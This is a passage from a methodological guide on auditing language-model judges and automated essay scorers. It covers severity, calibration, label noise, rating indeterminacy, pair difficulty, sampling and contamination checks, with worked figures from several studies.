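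Beyond these three numbers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer asked whether the engine suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores generalize to other tasks, and how they affect particular groups of test takers.

### Mainland China, and essays without meaning

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared scores from human raters and e-rater, the scoring engine of the testing organisation ETS, by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher marks than people did. Speaking Chinese doesn't explain this gap, since Bridgeman and colleagues (2014) report no such gap for Taiwan on the GRE, the admission test for graduate schools.

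The pattern was different on the TOEFL, ETS's English test for foreign students, where e-rater also inflated marks for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. The site suggests that some students had memorised well-built paragraphs, which human graders recognised as off-topic. A newer AI grader at ETS, however, gave Asian American students lower marks than human graders did.

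An average over all essays would have hidden each of these gaps, just as an overall kappa can hide a judge's bias toward one system. An auditor of judge models therefore needs to measure both severity and agreement separately for each system. Given their findings, Bridgeman and colleagues preferred to use e-rater's score on the GRE as a check on the human mark rather than average the two.

Perelman built software, the BABEL Generator, that writes meaningless essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) reports that several engines gave these essays high scores. The essays contained only the features that the engines measured. Researchers at ETS responded with a detector for them, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) presented in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Perelman argues in his 2020 paper that the detector solves a problem that does not exist,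 since no student could run the generator during an exam.

He has a point, because a detector for one generator doesn't stop the engine from relying on those features. But a nonsense essay would probably not pass an exam in which a person also reads every text. Many judge models work without a human reader, so an audit needs to include some fluent responses that deserve the lowest score. Ordinary test sets rarely include any, so a judge that rewards empty fluency can still do well on those tests.

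### Twelve language models as exam raters

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 applied the exam statisticians' methods to language models. Twelve judges from four providers marked 2,377 essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five skills. The other 1,400 were English essays from the Hewlett data, excluding the four sets of short answers about a text. Only eleven judges marked the English essays because one had become unavailable by then. The 110,571 calls cost about $460 in total.

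Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, but the proof of that order is weak because the record is in the author's own version control and reached a public archive only afterwards. The prompt limited answers to 100 tokens, so no judge could write out its reasons first, and the results may not apply to judges that do.

On the Portuguese essays, these judges correlate about equally well with the human marks, but their severities span 219 points. Six of them show how weakly correlation and severity are related. Negative numbers mean the judge marked lower than people did.

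| Judge | Correlation (Portuguese) | Severity, Portuguese (% of scale) | Severity, English (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −4.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | −5.5 | −16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but Llama scores the same Portuguese essay 149 points higher on average. The gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge amounts to more than one 40-point step on each of the five skills.

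Two trained raters had marked each of the Hewlett essays, so the judges can be compared with humans. The raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it, depending on the set. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the highest and lowest of eleven judges' averages will be further apart than those of two raters even if all are equally consistent. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times the raters'. Training probably explains part of the difference, since exam raters practise applying a shared standard and the judges had only a short scoring guide. Sunkavalli likens the judges to untrained raters.

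All twelve judges fail the 2012 rules on the Portuguese essays. None reaches a correlation of 0.70 with the human marks, and only Nova 2 Lite's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average (one standard deviation of the human marks is about 180 points). The low correlations are partly due to the human marks, which came from websites that correct practice essays. Nobody knows how well two of their graders would agree. On the English essays, the best judges' correlations with one trained rater were 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the set, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other rater.

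Severity is a bigger problem. Giving every Portuguese essay the average human mark would produce a root-mean-square error of about 180 points, and seven of the twelve judges had larger errors than that. Their PRMSE is negative, although they all rank the essays far better than chance.

### Two effects that did not appear

Sunkavalli expected severity to distort the choice of a judge as well. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their weighted kappa with the human marks, then corrected each judge's severity with offsets from the other half of the essays and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107.

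This is weak evidence that severity is harmless here. The top five judges were within 0.031 of one another, so the test could not have confirmed any reversal among them. The test also ranked the judges, not the systems being evaluated. If one judge scores some of the systems and a harsher judge scores the rest, the difference in severity directly affects the system ranking.

The other suspected problem was *halo*, in which a rater's overall impression affects sub-scores that should be independent, as when a rater who likes an essay's argument also raises the mark for its grammar. Halo appears as a correlation between sub-scores that the quality of the essay doesn't explain. Across the judges, this correlation averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained raters on two of the English sets. The difference was just above the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had fixed in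 advance.

But the judges and the raters had marked different essays on different skills. So Sunkavalli made another 7,700 calls to have the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, and analysed all the scores together. This time the judges had less halo than the raters. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge had more halo than the worse of the two raters on either set.

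The raters' marks had not changed, but their measured halo rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 because the calculation now included the judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because the second test came only after the result of the first was known. This is the same problem as in the Hewlett case, but here Sunkavalli found it before a critic did.

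Halo was also easy to reduce. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### How much can calibration repair?

The obvious way to correct a judge's severity is to have people mark some of the essays, measure the judge's average offset from their marks, and subtract it from all later scores. Sunkavalli tried this on essays not used to measure the offset.

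| Correction | Typical error (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset from 10 human-marked essays | 167 |
| Offset from 30 | 162 |
| Offset from 100 | 160 |
| Straight line fitted on 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of marks on 100 | 178 |

Ten essays already achieve most of the improvement. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result in the last row to overfitting, that is, to a method too flexible for 100 essays. There is a simpler explanation. With a human standard deviation of 180 points and the judges' average correlation of 0.515, the best possible straight line leaves an error of

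$$180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.515^2} \approx 154$$

and any method that gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human marks leaves

$$180 \times \sqrt{2\,(1 - 0.515)} \approx 177$$

Both values nearly match Sunkavalli's measurements. If this is right, more human-marked essays would hardly help with either method. The remaining error comes from the low correlation, which is partly due to the human marks.

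Calibration matters most when a score determines a decision. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays that should have passed according to the human marks. Adjusting its scores by an offset estimated from 100 essays cut wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the calibrated judge still got 26% of the decisions wrong. The calibrated version is much better for students, but a safety team that uses a judge to clear a model's responses might prefer the harsher original, since a wrongful pass does more harm there than a false alarm.

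A new model version needs a new calibration. When Sunkavalli compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, the successor scored the same essays 133 points lower on average, which a school would have mistaken for a sudden decline in its students' writing.

### Harsh or generous?

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study of university marking in which AI tools typically awarded higher marks than people did. That finding came in the same month as the numbers above, from which one might conclude the opposite, that language models are strict graders.

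Both can be true because a model's severity can change from one test to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge of the English essays but was too lenient in Zhu's checklist test. The tasks differed in many ways, but the scoring guide alone can have a large effect. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five sub-scores, severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge.

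A judge's bias also depends on which essays it marks. On the Portuguese essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people had, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is an artefact, because some essays land in the weakest fifth only because a human grader happened to mark them too low, and any second marking will tend to be higher. The English essays allow a check, because one rater's marks can sort the essays into groups while the other's serve as the reference. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four English sets, but showed no such effect on the third and the opposite effect on the fourth. A judge that compresses the scale will seem generous to a weak class and harsh to a strong one, and subtracting a single offset will not fix that.

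Pairwise verdicts avoid the problem, since a judge that only picks the better of two essays can't be harsh to both. No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, uses pairwise verdicts and has used AI judges for a year. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report that two people agree on the better piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the company's AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Unlike the Hewlett study, this compares single decisions, whether human or AI, with single human decisions. However, the figures come from the company that sells the service, and they don't show which kinds of essay account for the gap of two or three points.

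Christodoulou and Wheadon also write that the AI judges agree with one another more than people do. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to win an undeserved top mark from these judges, but this was a thought experiment, not a real one like the BABEL essays. After every assessment, she also reads the essays on which people and AI disagree most. She found that in most of these cases a person had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting.

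## What should a judge's verdicts be checked against?

When a judge disagrees with a reference label, the label may be wrong, as when people pressed the wrong button in No More Marking's assessments. Such cases still lower the judge's measured accuracy. How often they happen depends on where the labels come from, and auditors have four main sources.

| Reference | What it measures | What it costs | How it fails |
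|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd vote per item | What one person preferred | Little, since voters need no training | Random disagreement keeps even an ideal judge well below 100% |
| Several trained raters | A shared standard of quality | Several paid readings of every item, plus training | Raters can agree on the wrong thing, and averaging hides defensible disagreement |
| Checkable answers | Whether the final answer is correct | Almost nothing per label once the tasks exist | Leaves out clarity, tone and usefulness, and cannot rank two correct answers |
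| Items altered in a known way | Whether the judge notices one particular change | Model calls to make the edits, plus a person to check them | The edit may miss its aim, or differ from mistakes that real systems make |

The choice can reorder the judges, as Llama 3.3 70B's fall between MT-Bench and JudgeBench showed.

### The ceiling set by noisy votes

Suppose that on every item 80% of voters would prefer one response and 20% the other. An ideal judge always picks the majority's choice. If the auditor has only one vote per item, that vote goes against the majority on 20% of items, so the ideal judge scores 80%. A judge that scores 70% sides with the majority on about 83% of items (0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70), so its score understates how often it agrees with the majority.

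Single votes alone don't reveal this ceiling, but a second vote on some of the items does. Two voters agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. The calculation also runs backwards, from an observed agreement rate *a*:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With *a* at 0.68, this gives a ceiling of 0.80. The formula assumes that all items are equally contested. If half of them are unanimous and the rest split 60 to 40, the ceiling is still 80%, but two voters agree on 76% of items, so the formula gives 86%. For two-way votes, the true ceiling is between the agreement rate and the formula's value.

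*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models redraw scientific figures as editable slides, shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. Its judge matched 72.4% of the human votes that expressed a preference, while two annotators agreed with each other on only 59.1% of 154 pairs. The formula puts the ceiling at 71% or less, so the judge seems to have exceeded it. But with only 154 pairs, the human agreement rate is uncertain by about eight points either way, and the ceiling could be as high as 79%. The handling of ties matters even more. If the 59.1% includes pairs that an annotator called a tie, the comparable figure for the judge is its three-way agreement of 51% to 53%, which is lower than the agreement between the two annotators.

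Some samples labeled by more than one person are too small to show how much of a judge's error comes from ambiguous labels. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon a correct position when challenged, had two people label the same 30 items. The kappa between them was 0.395, while the kappa between people and the judge ranged from 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels. That may be right, but a kappa from 30 items has a margin of error of roughly 0.3. Ambiguity also doesn't always explain a judge's errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noisy labels can explain little of a judge's shortfall on those responses.

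Studies sometimes compare a judge with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, but compare people with one another, as the Hewlett study did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three software benchmarks with this problem. In one of them, nine students rated how readable pieces of code were. Mistral Large's agreement with the median rating (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.28, which was higher than the students' agreement with one another (0.23) but lower than the 0.40 found when each student was compared with the median of the other eight. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.17 to 0.19 on the same task, and over all items they scored below a held-out person on all three benchmarks.

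He and colleagues also explain why judges can look superhuman on the items that people dispute most. On code summaries where all three raters gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while human agreement was near zero. These items were selected because those three raters disagreed, so the raters' agreement has to be low. The selection doesn't lower the agreement of a rater who played no part in it. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and let the other two raters select the disputed items, the person appeared to beat them by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller.

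Counting a person's own vote in the majority can also inflate the human agreement figure. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers voted on each pair of graphic designs, and the paper reports that a single designer matches the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its formula divides the larger vote count by five, which includes each designer's own vote when determining the majority. The published figures imply that about 47% of pairs split three to two. In those pairs, removing one of the three majority votes leaves a tie. If such ties count as half a match, a held-out designer agrees with the other four only about 60% of the time. The 74.1% is still useful as the score a judge would get against these individual votes if it always sided with the panel's majority.

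### Reliable labels can measure the wrong thing

Adding raters reduces noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the label means what the auditor thinks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses SummEval because three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries on four qualities. This took a lot of work, with 19,200 scores from the experts alone. One judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

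The crowdworkers largely agreed with one another. Each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so a correction for noise would have made their labels look sound. Between the smallest and largest Qwen judges, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd stayed below 0.06. The experts' ratings were no better than the judge's at predicting the crowd's.

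Narayanan exposed the problem with a simple check, measuring how much of the variance in ratings was explained by which system wrote the summary. The answer was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. Labels that don't differ between systems are useless for checking a system ranking. The reason for the crowd's result is unknown. The experts had seen one another's first-round scores, which may have made their ratings more alike, but a clerical error would also explain the difference. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another, but the differences between systems would disappear.

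### When several labels are defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because an item has more than one reasonable reading, not because of noise or error. A sarcastic reply, for example, may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. They object to *forced choice*, the usual practice of making raters pick one label, and would rather collect a *response set*, meaning every label that a rater finds reasonable.

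Forcing raters to choose one label hides information that an auditor may need. Suppose 20% of raters call a reply toxic and 80% call it harmless. If none of the second group would also have accepted "toxic", 20% of raters find that label reasonable. If 30% of the second group would have accepted it, the figure is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 44%. A company that removes replies when at least 40% of raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep the reply in the first case and delete it in the second, although the forced votes are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced votes determine which sets of labels raters find reasonable only if the instructions give exactly one correct answer for each possible set.

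If a judge resolves its doubts differently from people, selecting judges by their agreement with people on forced choices can pick the wrong one. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues on 11 rating tasks, judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse at their intended task than judges selected by response sets. These results rest partly on simulation. The datasets had no human response sets, so the researchers had to assume how often people would accept a second label, and they based the range of assumptions on the judges' own behaviour.

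The remedies take little enough work to adopt anyway. An auditor can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable, or define a tie the same way for pairwise items. Where that isn't possible, raters can tick every acceptable label, and the auditor can compare how often people and the judge tick each one. If the forced votes already exist, it may be enough to collect both a forced choice and all acceptable labels on a sample of items. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting all acceptable labels for every item.

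### Checkable answers and known edits

Tasks with one correct answer avoid both problems. In Zhu and Zhang (2026), *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a program compares each final answer in an arithmetic task with the exact solution, without human or model judgment. But even perfect labels can be uninformative. Only about 16% of the original tasks had both right and wrong solutions among their four candidates. On the rest, all four candidates had the same label, so the labels could not be used to rank them.

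An auditor can get around this by introducing the mistakes deliberately. The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, takes responses from an existing benchmark and has a language model edit them. Some edits should not change the verdict, such as extra blank lines or spaces, indentation, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content. Others should change it, for example by making a response break the scoring guide. The harness also sends the judge exact copies of responses. A second model checks the edits, and a person can accept, correct or reject them.

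Dev and colleagues tried this with four judges on two safety benchmarks (FORTRESS and HarmBench), on student essays scored from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE), and on transcripts of AI agents (AgentHarm). Each test used about ten items, except those on AgentHarm, which used 16. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

| What changed | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
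|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (three kinds of edit) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| The correct label or score | 50% | 63% | 68% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both safety benchmarks (79% and 74%) and tied with GPT-4o on AgentHarm (91%). It cost about a twentieth as much per point of accuracy as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running each judge on each benchmark cost roughly two dollars or less.

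To test whether an edit changes a judge's verdict, an auditor should compare the verdict on the edited item with the same judge's verdict on the original, rather than with the benchmark score. A judge that always gives an essay a 3 when the benchmark score is 4 fails every comparison with the benchmark without ever changing its verdict. For this reason, Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording is doubtful. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected score on only 38% of the exact copies (first row of the table), so low scores after a layout edit may have nothing to do with layout. On HarmBench, judges did match the expected verdict less often after layout edits than on exact copies, but with ten items per judge, one changed verdict moves the match rate by ten percentage points.

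The edits also need checking. Reviewers accepted every edit on three benchmarks. On AgentHarm, they corrected 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation, mostly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. Without that review, a judge would have lost points for failing to find violations that weren't there.

Zhu and Zhang's constructed errors are better controlled. They built 85 sets of ten arithmetic solutions with identical wording, one correct and nine with a single mistake from a list of five human-like ones. A judge ranked each set four times, giving 3,060 comparisons of a correct solution with a wrong one, and guessing would get half of them right.

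| Size of the error, relative to the correct value | Judgments | Correct solution ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 96 | 76% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 556 | 79% |
| 1% to 10% | 932 | 81% |
| 10% to 100% | 1,068 | 99% |
| 100% or more | 408 | 90% |

The judge was reacting to the kind of mistake rather than its size. Larger errors seemed easier to spot overall, but large and small errors came from different kinds of mistake, and within four of the five kinds the judge did no better as the error grew. Its ranking of two wrong answers is therefore poor evidence of which one is further off. In one group of large off-by-one errors, it preferred the correct solution only 33% of the time, but the group's 36 judgments were nine comparisons repeated four times, too few to show a real preference for the wrong answer. The test also covered only one judge, one session and one type of task. Still, an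 auditor who plants errors should use several kinds and report each separately, since a good average may come from the kinds that are easy to spot.

### What can an auditor learn without labels?

Repeat agreement and position bias need no labels, because both compare a judge with itself. A preference for wordy answers is harder to measure. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* starts from a common model of pairwise verdicts, in which the log odds that a judge picks response *a*, shown first, over response *b* are

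$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Here θ is the quality of a response, *x* is 1 if it is wordy and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's bonus for wordiness, and κ is its bonus for the first position. If we add one point to the quality of every wordy response and subtract one point from *c*, every predicted verdict stays the same. A judge that favors wordy answers therefore gives the same verdicts that a fair judge would give if the wordy answers really were better. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*. The auditor can estimate κ, however, by showing the same two responses in both orders.

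Software that fits this model will still produce a "debiased" ranking by assuming that quality and wordiness are unrelated. In simulations, the correction helped when that was roughly true and did harm once the correlation between them passed a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up.

The proof assumes that each response has its own quality with no restriction on it, that its wordiness is fixed, and that quality and bias add together. An auditor can avoid the result by writing a terse and a wordy version of every answer and treating the two as equally good. Any consistent preference between the versions, after accounting for the order in which they are shown, is then bias. This replaces an assumption about all the responses with one about the edits, which a person can check by reading them.

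Other methods that don't use labels also depend on assumptions about the judge's errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts, provided that the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. One small model barely met that condition, accepting 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones, so a majority vote of its verdicts would have approved most of the wrong answers. Verdicts from several judges can reveal error rates if the judges err independently, but *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) rejects that assumption for models with overlapping training data.

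Even a few outside labels can help prevent harmful corrections to a judge's verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* also tests a rule that applies the correction for wordiness only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more labelled comparisons, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of responses, although the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. The rule was too cautious, however, and even with 40 labels it applied the correction only 59% of the time when doing so would have helped.

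Expert labels on a sample can also correct a judge's estimate of how often a system fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by combining a small expert-labelled set with many verdicts from the judge alone. The labelled sample has to include that system's outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it reads, so rates measured on one agent don't necessarily hold for another. An auditor who is comparing six systems and can afford 300 expert labels should spread them over all six.

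## Which items should every judge be given?

Expert labels are worth their cost only if the items resemble the material the judge will later grade. The auditor should therefore first define the *population*, which is all the requests and responses the audit will draw conclusions about, such as a month of traffic on a company's chatbot. The auditor then draws items from a list called the *sampling frame*, and every filter applied to that list narrows the conclusions the audit can support.

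Han and Kim kept 65,636 of 135,634 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They dropped long texts, conversations with more than one turn, and all but the first vote in each conversation. They also dropped votes for a tie or for "both bad", which made up 27% of the votes left at that stage. Their results therefore apply only where a person had a preference, and a judge's tie verdicts always counted against it. They included all languages and reported English separately, because an English-only sample would have left just three pairs of systems with at least 100 comparisons.

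### Strata and weights

A purely random draw contains few examples of anything rare. The auditor can avoid this by dividing the frame into *strata*, for example by task, language, length and difficulty, and drawing a set number of items from each. Han and Kim capped the number of comparisons per pair of systems, so that the most popular pairings would not dominate. Weights then restore the population figure:

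$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

$W_h$ is the share of the population in stratum *h*, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the judge's agreement with the reference labels there. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's traffic is short questions and 10% is long documents, and the auditor draws 200 items of each. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the short items and 65% of the long ones, the plain average is 75%, but the average weighted by traffic is 83%. Kappa is not an average, so the auditor has to weight the counts in the table of verdicts and labels first, then compute kappa from the weighted table.

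The mix of items can also favour one family of models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a comparison of models descended from Llama and Qwen. On five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions were much easier for one family than for equally strong models of the other. By selecting questions with certain features, the researchers could turn a near-tie into a lead of six to eleven points for either family. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but hand-picked items could skew a comparison of judges in the same way. Removing the lopsided questions isn't neutral either. The same paper reports that when Zheng and Yang did so, near-tied models from different families changed places more often than on random subsets of similar difficulty. Drawing items at random within strata is therefore easier to defend.

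All judges should get the same items, so that no judge scores lower because its items were harder. After the run, the auditor has to check that they all answered the same items, because judges can refuse, as two of Han and Kim's did on 76 and 39 of 10,000 requests. Refusals probably aren't spread randomly across items, so it is best to compare the judges on the items that all of them answered, and then again with each refusal counted as an error.

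### Difficulty is a gap between two responses

A hard mathematics problem makes an easy pairwise item if one response is correct and the other is nonsense. What makes the item hard for a judge is a small gap in quality between the responses. Suppose a judge picks the better response with probability

$$\sigma(a\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the gap and *a* is the judge's sharpness. The table compares a blunt judge with one that is twice as sharp.

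| Gap Δ | Blunt judge (*a* = 1) | Sharp judge (*a* = 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 11 points |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 points |

Only pairs with a moderate difference in quality show which of two judges is better. Both judges look random when the responses are equally good and excellent when the choice is very easy. RewardBench may have too many easy pairs to separate the strongest judges, since the best seven of the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested scored within 2.7 kappa points of one another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes the opposite problem in two judges whose separate scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. When asked to pick a winner, these judges often changed their pick between runs on questions where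 the scores were nearly equal.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured the effect of the gap with six small judges. One of their two collections contained 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders. The table shows how often four of the judges gave the same verdict both times, and how well their final rankings matched the teachers'.

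| Judge | Kept verdict, closest quarter of pairs | Kept verdict, widest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of all pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet they ranked the texts about equally well. Over both collections, a judge's consistency on the widest pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. That is only 12 data points from six judges, but theory points the same way. In the standard model of pairwise comparisons (the formula above with *a* = 1), reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood by

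$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$$

so an error on a close pair barely affects the estimated ranking.

This argument works only if the errors on close pairs are random. If a judge settles near-ties by length and one system is wordier than its rivals, those errors all favour the same system. On a leaderboard of similar systems, where most pairs are close, such errors could decide the order. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on such leaderboards. An auditor should therefore include both close and clear pairs and report the results separately.

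Brocai and Becker also advise choosing requests that produce responses of differing quality, rather than simply hard ones, since if every system fails a request, there is no gap in quality either. The auditor needs an estimate of the gap that doesn't come from the judges under test, such as the difference between two expert scores or the split among several votes. Brocai and Becker recommend no particular measure and know of no systematic study of how well annotator disagreement tracks the gap.

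### A threshold that the items put out of reach

Zhu and Zhang ran into this problem before they built their test with planted errors. They had 80 arithmetic tasks with four solutions each, and a Qwen judge gave the probability that each solution was correct after seeing some or all of its steps. They repeated a tenth of the measurements. They had decided in advance to require a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the ranking of the four solutions in the first run and in the repeat, but the median was 0.40.

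The judge's scores changed little between runs, with a median change of 0.0067 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 84% of tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two scores in a group was typically 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 million times smaller than the usual change between runs. The threshold, a median correlation of 0.90, was also stricter than it looks. With four solutions, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so (ties aside) at least half the groups must come back in exactly the same order to meet the threshold.

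More calls would not have solved this. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that estimates each score from repeated yes-or-no answers, using the recorded scores as the true probabilities. Even with 500 answers per score, or 748,000 calls, the design passed 0 of 500 simulated tests, and the median correlation was only 0.57. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. For a probability near one half, reducing the error to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ answers per score. No number of answers can separate scores that are exactly tied.

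The average difficulty of the tasks was a poor guide to how many would have both right and wrong solutions. The model that wrote the solutions got 78% of them right. If its successes had been independent, 63% of the tasks would have had a mix, but only 16% did, because solutions to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A pilot therefore has to count the mixed tasks directly.

It also has to compare the gaps with the noise. If each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*, two responses whose true scores differ by *g* appear in the right order with probability

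$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs agree on the order with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 95% agreement, *p* has to be 0.974 and *g* about 2.75*s*, which is roughly three times the median change in a score between runs. Here that would be 0.02, but the highest and lowest of the four scores were typically only 0.011 apart. Since a few scores changed far more than a normal distribution predicts, the gap actually needed was larger still.

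Zhu and Zhang derive a procedure from their failure:

1. Run a small pilot with repeats, and measure both the noise and the gaps.
2. Simulate how often a sound judge and a deliberately degraded one would pass the proposed threshold. The sound judge should pass at least 90% of the time, and the degraded one at most 10%.
3. Fix the threshold only if it separates the two, and decide in advance which pairs are too close to count.

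They estimate that such a pilot would have taken about 2% of their calls. When several judges take part, the rule for excluding close pairs has to use an outside estimate of the gap, because using each judge's own scores would give every judge a different set of items.

### Items that a judge may have seen

A judge can also do well on an item because the item was in its training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 800 RewardBench prompts shared a run of more than seven words with Preference 700K, a public collection of data for training models to score responses. The developers then cleaned their own dataset, which reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445. But 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match, down from 673.

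That kind of search requires access to the training data, which an auditor of hosted judges rarely has. The auditor can instead probe the model itself. Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of an essay and compared its continuation with the real one, using newly written synthetic essays as controls. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection looked suspicious. This is some evidence that the judges hadn't memorized the essays word for word, but it doesn't test whether they had memorized the essays' scores.

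Other probes work best on models that the auditor can run without a chat format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four such models keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions and a typing error. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE fell from first to last of the four on average across 20 benchmarks. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

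In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the next word of a text, with and without similar texts before it. The extra texts usually help with unfamiliar material but interfere with memorised material. On 11 open models with known training data, the resulting score was higher for a dataset the model had seen than for an unseen one about 95% of the time. The method largely failed on hosted models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models showed no clear difference between old and new datasets.

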